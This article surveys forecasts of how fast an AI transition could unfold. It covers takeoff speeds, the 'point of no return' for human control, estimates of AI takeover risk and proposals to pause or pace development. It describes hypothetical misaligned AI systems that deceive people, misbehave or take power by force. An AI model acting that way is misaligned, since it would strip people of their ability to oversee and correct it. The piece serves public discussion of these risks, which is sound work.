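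Slow decisions lengthen the transition only where change requires permission. Elsewhere, change goes ahead and the decisions come too late. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of viruses as well as vaccines, and a virus, unlike a vaccine, needs no factory or nurse to spread. They think attack and defence in computer security could both move at the speed of AI. A long transition is therefore not always safe, because the protective measures may be the slow part.

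### The point of no return

People could lose the ability to change the outcome long before the transition ends. thezvi lists several events that forecasters conflate, including the arrival of an AI with a particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, people dropping out of AI research, a visible takeover by AI, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome even if daily life still looks normal. In November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

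It isn't always clear what people mean by "loss of control". An OpenAI employee known as roon complained that some use it as a polite term for human extinction and others for something milder, such as a gradual loss of influence. A forecast of three months means very different things in the two cases.

The *Takeoff speeds report* separates how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast AI affects the world. Either can be fast while the other is slow. Regulation might spread the effects of a sudden jump in ability over decades. Or rules might keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, took power by force. In that case, anyone who watched only economic growth would have no warning.

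MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for an early deadline, because some safeguards are possible only before one country or company has the most powerful AI. After that, for example, it would have little reason to sign an agreement to share power.

### How long forecasters expect it to take

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, was for years the best-known advocate of a gradual transition. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. His best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take about half as long as the one before. Doublings of eight, four, two and one years would take 15 years in total, so people would have more than a decade of plainly abnormal growth in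 which to respond.

This guess has some support from history. In the report's table of past growth, each doubling of world output between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before, and since 1913 doubling times have always fallen by a smaller proportion. Davidson expected a few steeper drops, with one doubling taking a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and put the chance of a drop steeper than eight-fold at more than 20%. Thomas Larsen, who helped write AI 2027, thinks the concepts of "fast" and "slow" takeoff are so unclear that people should stop relying on them.

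Christiano is now much more pessimistic about the near future. In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026 and included in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said the risk of an AI takeover was high within three years and meaningful within 6 to 12 months. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be around 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that the risk of a takeover in that year is nearer 10% than 1%.

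Paul Christiano accepts that he was wrong about the speed of AI progress, and now thinks that ten years of it in one year is possible. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, two recent developments changed his mind: AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report on Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, Patel's other guest on the subject, argued for four or five years of progress in one, and told Patel that five years would be roughly the jump from GPT-3 to Mythos 5.

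In his second lecture, Christiano argued that mathematics advanced more in October than in the previous decade and asked what would happen if machine learning did the same, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but pointed out that it also attracts far more money. The weakness of this comparison, as of Patel's similar one, is that new training methods take far longer to check than proofs. Christiano also says that his percentages are his own judgement and that no quantitative model or set of past cases supports them.

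The transition could still be slow by his 2018 definition. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 but robots and factories took years to multiply, world output might well double over four years before it doubled in one. Even so, people might have lost control in the first months of the transition.

Others who follow the same evidence disagree more about when the transition would start than about how long it would last. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Ajeya Cotra told Wiblin that a year or less might pass between AI automating AI research and the arrival of superintelligence too powerful to control.

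| Forecast | Starts when | Ends when | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI automates AI research | Superintelligence is too powerful to control | Perhaps a year or less |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, median path | AI does all the coding | Superintelligence arrives | 13 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI matches human research effort | A century of technology exists | Less than 10 years |
| Christiano's guess of 2017 | World output begins an eight-year doubling | World output has doubled in one year | About 15 years |

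The four forecasts contradict each other less than they appear to. The first two are about what AI can do and the last is about what the economy produces, so a year of very fast AI progress could happen during the first doubling of Christiano's fifteen.

### Buying an extra year or two

The dangerous part of the transition may last only a year, in which case an extra year would double its length. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used the time to make their models safe. If ten years of AI progress would otherwise take one year, an extra year cuts the average speedup from ten-fold to five-fold, and two extra years cut it to about 3.3-fold.

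Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like that of employees, much as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step. Amodei is asking companies to take the time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

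Christiano wants companies to go further and pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their research secrets and model weights (the files that contain a trained model). He argues that if a company builds a very dangerous model and then stops, a rival state may steal the model and carry on. The company would then be in a close race and could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its own models misbehaving.

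Similarly, Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than lawmaking, so governments would have to prepare ways to constrain it beforehand and use them when the evidence justified it. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) calls this ability "capability restraint" and lists it with safety progress and risk evaluation as one of three things that safe development needs. MacAskill also favours slowing the explosion, and suggested economic growth of about 10% a year as a good pace, similar to China's at its fastest.

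### Objections to slowing down

Amodei himself gives the most obvious objection to a pause. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Every year of delay would leave some patients in that position. A one-year pause may delay cures by less than a year, since drug trials already take most of the time needed to develop a cure and could continue while companies paused work on new models.

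A pause can also come too early. When campaigners called for one in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Patel's discussion with Erdil and Kokotajlo appears under a related objection, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

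Christiano's worry about theft supports the opposite choice. Time is most useful when the models are most like the dangerous ones, but stopping is hardest by then. The choice depends largely on whether companies could secure their models quickly, and he thinks their present security is too weak.

The usual argument against one side slowing down is that its rivals could catch up. Amodei says refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, so the later steps he proposes require other companies and countries to join. thezvi thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up during a pause and not enough about theft.

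To limit the rate of progress, a regulator would also have to measure it. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could not rule out a speedup of 1.3 times or of 3 times, so a regulator could hardly enforce a cap at twice the old pace. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping people in control would need such a cap, but he knows no good way to set or enforce one. A regulator could more easily limit things it can count, such as the number of chips in a training run, but better software would let the same chips do more and more.
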